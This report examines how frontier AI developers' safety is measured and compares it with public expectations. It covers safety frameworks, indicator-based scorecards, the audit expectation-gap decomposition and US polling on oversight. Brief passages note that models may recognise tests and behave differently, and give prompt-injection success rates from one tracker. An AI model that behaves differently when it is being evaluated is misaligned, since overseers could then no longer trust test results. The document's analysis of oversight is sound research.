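# Measuring frontier AI developers' safety performance against public and regulatory expectations

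## Frontier AI developers and those who judge their safety

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, academics, non-profit groups and governments have tried to measure how safely these companies work and to compare the results with what the public expects and the law requires. The expectation gap is the difference between the safety that society expects of developers and the safety they deliver. Measuring it requires a standard and evidence about the companies, and different kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions about the same company.

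### Who the developers are

No authority keeps an official list of frontier AI developers. The World Internet Conference, a China-based body, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with contributors from companies and universities in several countries. The report defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026) accepts training compute as a workable proxy, provided the definition keeps pace with what models can do.

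The leading group of developers is small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five top developers used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The estimates have wide margins of error, with Google DeepMind's ranging from 1.0 to 2.5 million. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, was called xAI before SpaceX folded it into its AI unit, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Many documents still call it xAI.

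Chinese developers follow closely, largely with open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone may download. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared such models with closed ones on a fixed capability index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reported that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which put it about three months behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that the lag in cyberattack and defence skills was six to seven months in October.

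Assessors differ in which of these companies they cover. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, covers nine companies, the five above plus Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and France's Mistral. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the twelve companies that had published a policy on severe risks. Only five companies appear in both, the same five whose chips Epoch counts, and Moonshot appears in neither.

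### What "safety" covers

Most measurements deal with some mix of four concerns. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, for instance to break into a power company's network. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Harm to users includes the cases behind a growing number of lawsuits, in which families allege that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and others encouraged or affirmed self-harm before a suicide. Security of model weights matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. (A developer that publishes its weights has nothing of this kind to steal, and has given up much of its control over misuse.)

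The evidence on these concerns is uneven. Misuse, false information and damage to critical systems have already caused considerable real harm, according to the World Internet Conference report, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophic loss of control remain poorly understood. Graders have to judge a company on loss of control by looking at its preparations, because they can't do it by counting past disasters.

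### Documents, tests and scores

A safety framework is a policy that a developer writes and publishes on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically names capability thresholds, such as a given level of skill at cyberattacks, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A system card is narrower. The developer writes it too, and publishes it with a particular model to report that model's tests, risks and safeguards.

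A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could cause serious harm. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation, because a careless test makes a model look less capable than it is. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on these tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

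In external testing, people from outside the company examine the model, usually before release. How much they can see varies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model for testing. Anthropic's stated practice was to give outside evaluators access through its API, which lets software reach a model remotely, and to store none of their content. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

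An indicator is one observable item that a grader scores as evidence of safety performance. For example, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks a 2023 commitment to protect model weights into three yes-or-no indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. A composite index is a single score or grade computed from many indicators. The Future of Life Institute's index combines 37 indicators into one letter grade per company.

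### Promises, procedures, behaviour and harm

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. To judge how well the developer handles this risk, an outsider can look at what the developer promised, what its staff did, how the model behaves, or what happened in the world.

Promises are the easiest to collect because companies publish them. Ten of the twelve frameworks that METR analysed cover the risk of offensive cyber capability. In its framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to serious steps like pausing development, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company has kept its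 word. They also caution that a documented commitment may not match what the company does.

Evidence about procedures fills part of that gap. It can show whether staff ran the cyber tests before release, how thoroughly they tested the model, whether anyone outside the company checked the work, and whether anyone could have delayed the launch. System cards and questionnaires give some of this information, but mostly in the company's own words, and on some subjects almost nothing is public. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the security of model weights. The average was 17%, and eleven companies received zero. A zero means that they found no sufficient public documentation, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would get the same score as one that leaves its weights unguarded.

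Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour directly. A test for help with cyberattacks can measure two separate things: how much of an attack the model can carry out, and how readily it does so for someone who should not have its help. Anthropic's Mythos is an extreme case of capability. It found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working exploits for them, at costs that could fall below $50 a run. Such a result raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet, but it does not show that the developer was careless. Tests of the safeguards can mislead, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that flaws may remain even when a red team (people who attack a system to find its flaws) finds none.

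The other measures are all meant to prevent real-world harm, such as an intrusion carried out with a model's help and the damage it causes. Evidence of this harm is the slowest to arrive because investigators have to discover the attack, then establish that a model contributed and which one. The number of known incidents also depends on how many people use the model and what criminals happen to try, so a developer with few customers can have a clean record despite poor safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says incident reporting is so limited that it is hard to tell how well current practices reduce risk.

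A developer can therefore do well on one kind of evidence and badly on another. Its framework may set a strict cyber threshold, but its staff may test hastily, with weak elicitation, and conclude that the model falls below it. The developer has then formally kept its commitments, but the safeguards never take effect. Or the staff may test thoroughly and build effective safeguards, but a thief may steal the weights and run the model without those safeguards.

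In 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos, and in June it released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds, though the government later lifted the restriction. In July Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, a C+. The index's panel graded the company's practices, largely from documents, while the government was worried about what one model could do. The grade was therefore not a finding that Fable 5 was safe to release, and the suspension order does not prove that its safeguards were bad.

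### Who wants to know, and why

A regulator with limited staff has to choose which company to investigate, so it helps to know where a developer's practice departed from a specific promise. For example, a model might cross the cyber threshold in the developer's own tests and go on sale without the safeguards its framework requires. Under California's SB 53, such a breach can bring a fine, but an overall grade could hide it if the developer scored well on whistleblowing and research. A government deciding whether a model should be released at all needs early evidence of how the model behaves. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities.

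Legislators care less about how companies rank than about what the whole industry leaves undone. The low scores for weight security seem to justify a law, but because they are based on public documents, they do not show whether companies fail to protect their model weights or protect them without disclosing it. A duty to report to the government would be enough if companies already protect their weights, but otherwise the law has to require the protection itself.

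Someone buying a model wants information about the version on sale, as used in their own setting. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the index scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production. Test results come closer to what a buyer needs. One risk for a buyer is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026 the security company Gray Swan found that such attacks, within 15 attempts, compromised one of Google's Gemini 4 models 2.3% of the time and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. These results still leave out things that may matter most to a particular buyer. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives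 the example of a law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts and has to know how the supplier stores them.

Investors need to estimate how likely lawsuits, fines and product suspensions are, and how much they would cost. Grading companies' safety practices is not enough for this, because two companies with identical safeguards face different risks if one has a hundred times as many users. Prospective employees want to know what happens to staff who object, and a written policy is weak evidence of that. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

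Voters choose among candidates and laws, rarely among AI companies, and few will read a system card. They can use a rough answer to whether the industry meets the standard they expect and whether it is improving. A single letter grade is easiest to justify for this audience, but voters are also the least able to check what went into it.

### How company scorecards arose

Public scoring of AI developers began in October 2023, when Stanford researchers published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies disclose. Fortune (2023) reported an average score of 37 out of 100 and a top score of 54. Late that month, ahead of the AI Safety Summit in Britain, six companies released their safety policies at the UK government's request. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues graded the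 policies against the government's list of good practices and found that no company met more than 82% of the practices.

One of those reviewers, Zach Stein-Perlman, also built AI Lab Watch, a tracker of developers' efforts against catastrophic risk. The non-profit SaferAI began rating safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute released its first AI Safety Index, covering six companies, on December 11, 2024 (Hardin, 2024, *AI Safety Index Released*). The institute uses indicators from SaferAI and research data from AI Lab Watch, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. In 2025, Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments, and Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks.

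By July 2026 the institute had published the fourth edition of its company grades. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the grades were "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), though he was assessing his own institute's influence. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker followed in December, with scores for individual models instead of grades for companies.

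## Splitting the expectation gap into its parts

Accountants have argued about an expectation gap in auditing for half a century, and their way of dividing it also applies to AI developers. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of people who cannot check them. When the company collapses soon after a clean audit report, those people want to know why nobody warned them. In this comparison, the AI developer corresponds to the auditor, since each is the party whose work falls short of what others expected.

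### Liggio's gap and Porter's

Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, introduced the term "expectation gap" in 1974. Pierce and Kilcommins (1997), in *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap*, quote his definition of it as the difference between the levels of performance "envisioned by the independent accountant and by the user of financial statements". This definition compares only the two groups' ideas of an audit, so if auditors and investors agreed completely on what an audit should involve, the gap would be zero even if auditors then did it badly.

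Brenda Porter's New Zealand doctoral thesis, *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society* (1990), split the gap between society's expectations of auditors and their performance into three parts. (Later researchers mostly cite her 1993 article.) The unreasonable-expectations gap, which Porter called the reasonableness gap, consists of duties that people want auditors to have but that no auditor could reasonably take on, such as guaranteeing that a client is solvent. The deficient-standards gap consists of reasonable duties that neither the law nor the profession's rules yet impose. The deficient-performance gap consists of duties that auditors already have but perform badly. Porter proposed educating the public about the first, extending auditing standards to cover the second, and enforcing existing standards more strictly to deal with the third.

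The split then depends on which duties count as reasonable. Porter considered a duty reasonable if it fit the auditor's role in society and its benefits exceeded its costs. Nobody had costed the duties one by one, so Porter instead checked whether the officers of audited companies and the people in finance who rely on audits both wanted auditors to perform the duty. Officers know what audits cost and tend to want fewer duties, while investors and lenders see the benefits and tend to want more, so a duty that both groups support is probably worth its cost.

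### The surveys

In 1989, Porter surveyed two broad groups in New Zealand about 30 suggested duties of auditors. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) describes these groups as the financial community, which included auditors, company officers, analysts and auditing academics, and the general public, which included lawyers and financial journalists. Porter attributed 50% of the gap to deficient standards, 34% to unreasonable expectations and 16% to deficient performance. Auditors would therefore have closed about a sixth of the gap by doing everything the rules required.

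The proportions vary by country. Porter and Gowthorpe later compared New Zealand with the United Kingdom on a longer list of 51 duties. According to Quick, deficient standards were again the largest part of the gap in New Zealand, but unreasonable expectations were the largest part in the UK.

In 2023, Kumari and Ajward's *Whether the audit expectation-performance gap is expanding amid changes in audit landscape?* reported a more recent replication from Sri Lanka, based on 1,025 completed questionnaires about 49 possible duties of auditors. Respondents said whether auditors already had each duty, how well they performed it on a scale of one to five, and whether they should have it. Thirty-three of the duties contributed to the gap. Kumari and Ajward attributed 56% of the gap to deficient standards, 25% to deficient performance and 19% to unreasonable expectations.

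Those percentages weight each duty by the share of people whose expectation went unmet. In a plain count, 15 of the 33 duties fall under deficient standards (45%), 10 under deficient performance (30%) and 8 under unreasonable expectations (24%). Deficient standards are the largest group either way, but they exceed half only in the weighted figures. Kumari and Ajward had sorted the 49 duties in advance, and six that they had listed as unreasonable later passed the test of reasonableness. The final tally leaves out these six, although they belong under deficient standards by Porter's definition. Including them would push the weighted share for deficient standards above 56%.

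### The identity, and what it rules out

Let E stand for the duties that society expects, R for those it can reasonably expect, S for those that a law or commitment requires, and P for those that developers perform. Then

E − P = (E − R) + (R − S) + (S − P)

The three brackets are the unreasonable-expectations gap, the deficient-standards gap and the deficient-performance gap. R and S each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Each letter stands for a list of duties, and a minus sign means "on the first list but not on the second". Suppose the public expects a developer to perform ten duties. Seven are reasonable, rules require four of those seven, and the developer performs three of the four. The gap is seven duties, of which three are unreasonable, three are reasonable but not required, and one is required but not performed.

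This works reliably only if everything on each list also appears on the one before it, which is often not the case. Suppose the same developer performs only two of its four required duties, but also performs two reasonable ones that nobody requires. It performs four duties in total, the same number it is required to perform, so subtracting the totals gives a deficient-performance gap of zero even though the developer has broken two obligations.

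The cure is to sort the duties one at a time. Take each duty that people expect and the developer does not perform. If a law or commitment requires it, it belongs to deficient performance. If nothing requires it but it is reasonable, it belongs to deficient standards. Whatever remains is an unreasonable expectation. In the example, the six unmet duties now come out as two, one and three. (The order of the questions matters if a law demands something impossible. Sorted this way, the failure counts against the developer, though the fault lies with the law.)

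Since these are lists, some calculations make no sense. Subtracting a developer's C+ from the 80% of the public who want some safeguard is meaningless, because a grade and a percentage of people have no common unit. A gap of six duties is not necessarily worse than a gap of three, because a missing whistleblowing policy and unguarded model weights each count as one duty. The total also depends on how finely the list divides duties. Wang and colleagues split the protection of weights into three indicators, so a company that does nothing to protect them misses three duties on their list but would miss only one on a coarser list. For the same reason, shares based on Porter's 30 duties and on Kumari and Ajward's 49 are not strictly comparable. Weighting duties by the number of disappointed people doesn't help much, because it measures how widespread a complaint is, not how much harm neglecting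 the duty could do.

### Expecting as predicting and as demanding

To "expect" something of someone can mean believing that they will do it or wanting them to do it. Before the Battle of Trafalgar, Admiral Nelson wanted to signal that England "confides" that every man will do his duty, meaning that it was confident of this. The signal book had a signal for "expects", but the officer would have had to spell out "confides" letter by letter. The fleet therefore saw "expects", which turned a statement of confidence into something closer to an order. Dennis (2010), in *What Do You Expect?*, uses the story to argue that research on auditing has confused beliefs about what auditors do with desires about what they should do. Information can correct a false belief, but someone with an unmet desire may already be well informed.

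Anthropic's *The AI Expectations Gap*, published in October 2026, is about predictions. It compares a Morning Consult poll of 10,980 US adults with a poll of 1,334 Anthropic staff. Its best-known result is that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as reported in NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The two groups differ much less about the present. About a quarter of each think a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. So they mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve, which involves no failure of duty, and later events will show who was right.

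People can disagree in their predictions and still make the same demands. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the public and experts make very different predictions about AI, but both want more personal control over it and worry that regulation will fall short. Hopes differ from both predictions and demands. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, but hardly anyone would say that a developer is failing in a duty until cancer is cured.

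In the identity, E has to be a list of demands. If it were a list of predictions, the gap would be zero when most people predicted that AI companies would cut corners on safety and the companies did so. A pollster who wants to measure E therefore has to ask what developers should do, and ask separately what people think developers do or will do.

### Performance as perceived and as it is

Porter's P was performance as society perceives it. That suits a profession worried about lawsuits and its reputation, but it is a poor measure of safety.

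Kumari and Ajward's survey shows how far perceptions can stray from actual performance. They treated a duty as badly performed if its average rating was 2.9 or lower and at least 20% of respondents found the work substandard, counting "can't judge" answers as well as "poorly" toward the 20%. Respondents who didn't know what auditors do could therefore count against them. The auditors were biased in the opposite direction, and for every duty, fewer than 20% of them rated their own profession's work as substandard. We can't determine from a questionnaire which group was closer to the truth.

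*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the global accountants' association ACCA, deals with this by adding a "knowledge gap" between what auditors do and what the public thinks they do. Of the 11,000 people ACCA surveyed in eleven countries, only 34% picked the correct description of an audit, and 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job. People who believe this will blame bad auditing for every bankruptcy. ACCA used regulators' inspections of audit files as its evidence of auditors' actual performance.

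Mistakes in the other direction would be more worrying with AI. If people wrongly believe that a government agency inspects every powerful model before release, they will see a smaller gap than there is and have no reason to ask for an inspection law.

For AI developers, P should mean what they actually do, and poll answers about how well they are doing belong in a separate measure of public knowledge or trust. Developers' actual performance is hard to determine, and graders who work from public documents see only what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave zeros for undisclosed security. It would be more accurate to mark such a duty "unknown" rather than unperformed, and to report the gap as a range. If a developer neglects two required duties and nobody can tell whether it performs three others, its deficient-performance gap is between two and five.

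### One duty worked through

Polls generally find that the public wants independent review of AI models before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to involve any. Some do so anyway. Anthropic, for example, gave the UK AI Security Institute an early snapshot of a model.

The duty looks reasonable by Porter's test, at least in some form. The developers would bear most of the cost, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed close access for outside evaluators. But "independent review before release" can mean several things, and these meanings fall into different parts of the gap.

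| What people want | Situation | Part of the gap | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test the model before release | The developer promised this and skipped it | Deficient performance | The developer, or whoever can enforce the promise |
| Outsiders test the model before release | The developer never promised it and does not do it | Deficient standards | Legislators, or the developer by choice |
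| Outsiders can block the release | No rule gives them this power | Deficient standards if the power is reasonable, otherwise unreasonable expectations | Legislators, after deciding whether it is reasonable |
| Outsiders guarantee that the model is harmless | No test can establish this | Unreasonable expectations | Anyone who can explain the limits of testing |

If a developer has outsiders test its model when no rule requires it, the public gets what it wants and that duty no longer counts toward the gap. The rules are still deficient, because the developer could stop without breaking any of them. A legislator should therefore also keep a list of the reasonable duties that developers perform only by choice.

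The timing of a review matters too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's argument that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR points out that most of the company's autonomy tests were no longer hard enough for the model, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Independent review like this is useful, but METR's evidence included the model's published system card, so the review came too late to affect the release. Someone who had pointed out the same weakness earlier could have asked for better evidence while the company could still delay the launch. A grader who records only whether an external review took place would miss this difference.

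### Who decides what is reasonable

Porter's test gives the audited companies something close to a veto, because a duty cannot pass if their officers reject it. It also gives no vote to the public outside finance, and Kumari and Ajward kept that rule. Dennis objects that the method assumes, without proving, that company officers and investors think only about costs and benefits, that everyone else would count the same things as benefits, and that a duty's reasonableness depends only on whether its benefits exceed its costs. Anything else people want from an audit is then "unreasonable" by definition.

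In Sri Lanka the veto made little difference because company officers and financial users endorsed the same 41 duties. It could matter a great deal with AI, where developers would take the place of the audited companies, and the developers' customers and investors would take the place of the financial community. The victim of an attack that a criminal carried out with a model's help may be neither a customer nor an investor, and would then have no say in which protections were reasonable.

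The choice of R affects how much of the gap is attributed to deficient standards and how much to unreasonable expectations, but not the total, because R cancels out of the identity. If developers persuade an assessor that a duty is too expensive, the assessor moves that duty from deficient standards to unreasonable expectations, and a problem for legislators is treated as a public misunderstanding. Accountants have already had this dispute. Pierce and Kilcommins cite critics who saw the profession's enthusiasm for educating the public as a wish to narrow the gap on its own terms. They also cite a 1988 report by the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants, which found that the public was largely ignorant of what auditors do but that most of its expectations were reasonable and achievable.

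An assessor has to decide which duties count as reasonable, but can do so openly by naming each duty that falls outside R and giving the reason. If the reason is that no known method can fulfill the duty, that is a technical claim that outside experts can check and new research may overturn. Excluding a duty because it would cost too much depends on how much a person thinks safety is worth, so the assessor should also show how the shares would change if the contested duties counted as reasonable.

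### When the public and a regulator disagree

The identity treats "society" as having a single list of demands. But the public might want developers to publish the full results of their dangerous-capability evaluations, while a security agency wants the details kept secret so attackers can't use them. If E includes both demands, every developer must fail one of them. If it includes only the demands everyone shares, the measurement omits the dispute, which may be the most important thing to know about.

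It is better to list public and regulatory expectations separately and report a gap for each, because a single gap would count the public's disagreements with the legislature against the developer. Once the regulator makes an expectation a binding rule, that rule belongs to S. If the law doesn't require publication, a developer that keeps its results secret has complied with it. The public may still be right to want publication, but as Dennis says of auditing, people who want a duty that the legislature has declined to impose disagree with the legislature, not the auditor.

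### When expectations fall

E − P can shrink without any developer becoming safer, because people may come to expect less. This is an improvement if they learn that no test can prove a model harmless and stop demanding a guarantee, which narrows the unreasonable-expectations gap in the way Porter intended. But people may also give up a reasonable demand because they have got used to companies ignoring it. E − P falls in both cases, so the total alone can't be used to tell them apart.

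Expectations can also rise. ACCA thinks the audit gap has lasted since the 1970s, through several rounds of reform, partly because the public expected more of auditors as they accomplished more. The gap can therefore stay constant while performance improves, and it can shrink because people have given up expecting better.

One safeguard is to report R − P next to E − P. R − P covers the reasonable duties that developers do not perform, whether or not they are required, and it stays the same when the public loses interest. If E − P falls from seven duties to five while R − P stays at four, developers have not improved. R can also change as methods improve or assessors grow more lenient, so assessors need to keep a record, from year to year, of why each duty is in R.

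## Measuring what the public expects

Researchers have to ask people to establish E, the list of duties society expects of developers, and the answers depend a good deal on the question. Pollsters can ask whether people support one proposal, have them choose between policies, compare AI with an industry they know, or have them weigh safety against delay. A slower method is to give a small group of citizens evidence and several days to discuss it.

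### Single proposals and forced choices

The simplest survey question describes a proposal and asks whether respondents support or oppose it. The polling company Verasight put several proposals to 1,690 US adults on June 18–19 for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published in July. It found that 89% supported independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 53% supported it strongly. The same share, 89%, supported requiring companies to disclose their safety-test results, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a risky system.

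Supporters and opponents of independent review add up to 100%, so the figures don't include anyone who was unsure. A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, asked about a similar duty, mandatory safety tests before release, and allowed "not sure" as an answer. It found 71% in favour, 13% against and 16% unsure. Support was 85% among people with an opinion, so undecided respondents could account for most of the difference between the two polls.

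In Gallup's research with SCSP, a US technology-policy group, majorities also favour independent expert testing. Such a result shows that a proposal would meet little resistance, but not whether people would prefer something else, which forced-choice questions are designed to test.

The AI Policy Institute used both kinds of question in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11 through opt-in online panels and asked about federal oversight in eight ways.

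| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
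| Support or oppose mandatory tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Support or oppose a formal review process | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Support or oppose national-security testing | 59% | 23% | 18% |

The eight questions differ in the policies they describe as well as in their wording, so the range from 59% to 78% is only partial evidence for the institute's claim that support survives changes of wording. The 78% of respondents who favoured standards were offered a very weak alternative, under which users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and model producers none. The 59% supported a programme of government testing after reading critics' warning that it could give the government too much influence over private companies.

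A cleaner test keeps one option fixed and changes the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) twice offered voters a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, in almost identical words. The share choosing the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could truthfully report either number as the share of voters who chose a ban. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included safety rules.

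The same thing happens in Australia. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) reports that 36% of 2,010 people surveyed in January 2026 chose strict rules when they could also choose a balanced approach. Without the balanced option, 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones (Minderoo, 2026). The available options also matter when interpreting Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In that poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted May 15–18, 80% prioritized protecting the public and 19% prioritized promoting innovation. The question shows which goal voters put first, but many of the 80% may want a good deal of both.

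Comparing AI with a familiar industry gives people a standard they already understand, but it doesn't automatically raise support. When the AI Policy Institute asked about drug-style review, 68% supported it, about the same as for its questions that mentioned no other industry. Only 55% supported working with other countries on shared standards, which the pollsters likened to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. People may also have different parts of the comparison in mind. "Like new drugs" could mean clinical trials, a regulator's veto or a long wait.

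### Citizens who have time to learn

A Deliberative Poll is designed to estimate what people would think if they knew more about an issue. The organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. A control group answers the questions without the discussion, so the organisers can tell whether opinions would have changed anyway. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers, so their conclusions don't apply directly to frontier models.

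Stanford FSI describes another set of deliberations, which dealt with AI agents. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but were open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. An ordinary poll would probably have recorded their caution but missed this condition, which is the part a developer could act on.

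Switzerland has tried a citizens' assembly on AI, which produces recommendations instead of percentages. Forty participants deliberated for four days and wrote 20 proposals, according to the technical university EPFL. Even if the organisers had drawn those forty at random, a vote among them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so an assembly is a poor way to estimate how many people hold a view. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding how much risk a society is prepared to bear for the things it values. That decision needs time and argument, but does not require members to diagnose a technical emergency.

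### Confidence in companies and governments

Some of the most quoted polls measure trust, which is closer to what people predict than to what they demand. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67% of US adults surveyed February 17–23 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. In 2024 the figures were 62% and 59%.

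The total for government changed little because two large shifts largely offset each other. Lack of confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which seems a likelier explanation than a change in what either group wants from a regulator. These answers therefore don't belong in E, but they are still useful for deciding who should carry out a duty that people do want. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside government and the industry, to regulate AI.

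The Swiss population survey that EPFL reported alongside the assembly found a similar order of trust. In that survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, 42% trusted the Swiss authorities and 10% trusted technology companies. But the Swiss named the protection of personal data as the top political priority (68%), and American questions about frontier safety mostly leave that subject out. An assessor who took E from those American polls would miss it. Multi-country polls don't yet solve this problem. CIP's Global Dialogues project had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, and its organisers warn that it is not a nationally representative poll.

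### Where the figure of 4,000 comes from

The best-known attempt to quantify the expectation gap for AI draws on the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, in which University of Queensland researchers surveyed 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported that 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but that experts estimate AI is at least 4,000 times riskier. The ratio rises to 30,000 when based on AI experts' estimates alone, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

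Noetel's article gives the ratio without showing the calculation, but its other figures are enough to reconstruct it. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000 deaths a year. Noetel's comparison with five Dreamliners crashing every day gives about the same total if each carries about 330 people.

The figure of 600,000 deaths a year must be an expected value, since AI is not killing that many people now. It is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the deaths it would cause, spread over the years in which it might happen. Over the 75 years to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year adds up to 45 million. The lowest forecast Noetel cites is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and at that probability the average catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people.

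Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 would produce an average of about that size. Its superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median chance of about 2.13% that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.38% that it would cause extinction. Take extinction as eight billion deaths and any lesser catastrophe as 800 million:

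0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million ≈ 44.4 million expected deaths

44.4 million ÷ 75 years ÷ 150 deaths a year ≈ 3,950

The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and 3%, which the same steps convert to about 28,000. The method is a reconstruction, but it is probably similar to the one the researchers used, since it comes close to both published ratios.

### How the ratio moves

The ratio of AI risk to flying risk depends heavily on the unit. Spread over eight billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person per year. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. AI is therefore about 2,250 times as dangerous as flying for someone who flies once a year, and 225 times for someone who takes ten flights. Dividing the 2% chance by the risk of one flight gives a ratio of 600,000, but that compares a disaster somewhere in the world over 75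 years with one passenger's risk on one trip. Deaths per year is the more defensible unit because AI has no natural equivalent of a flight.

The definition of catastrophe matters even more. If every catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity and extinction gets no extra weight, the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate gives a ratio of about 1,500. The 0.38% chance of extinction therefore accounts for more than half of the original ratio of 4,000.

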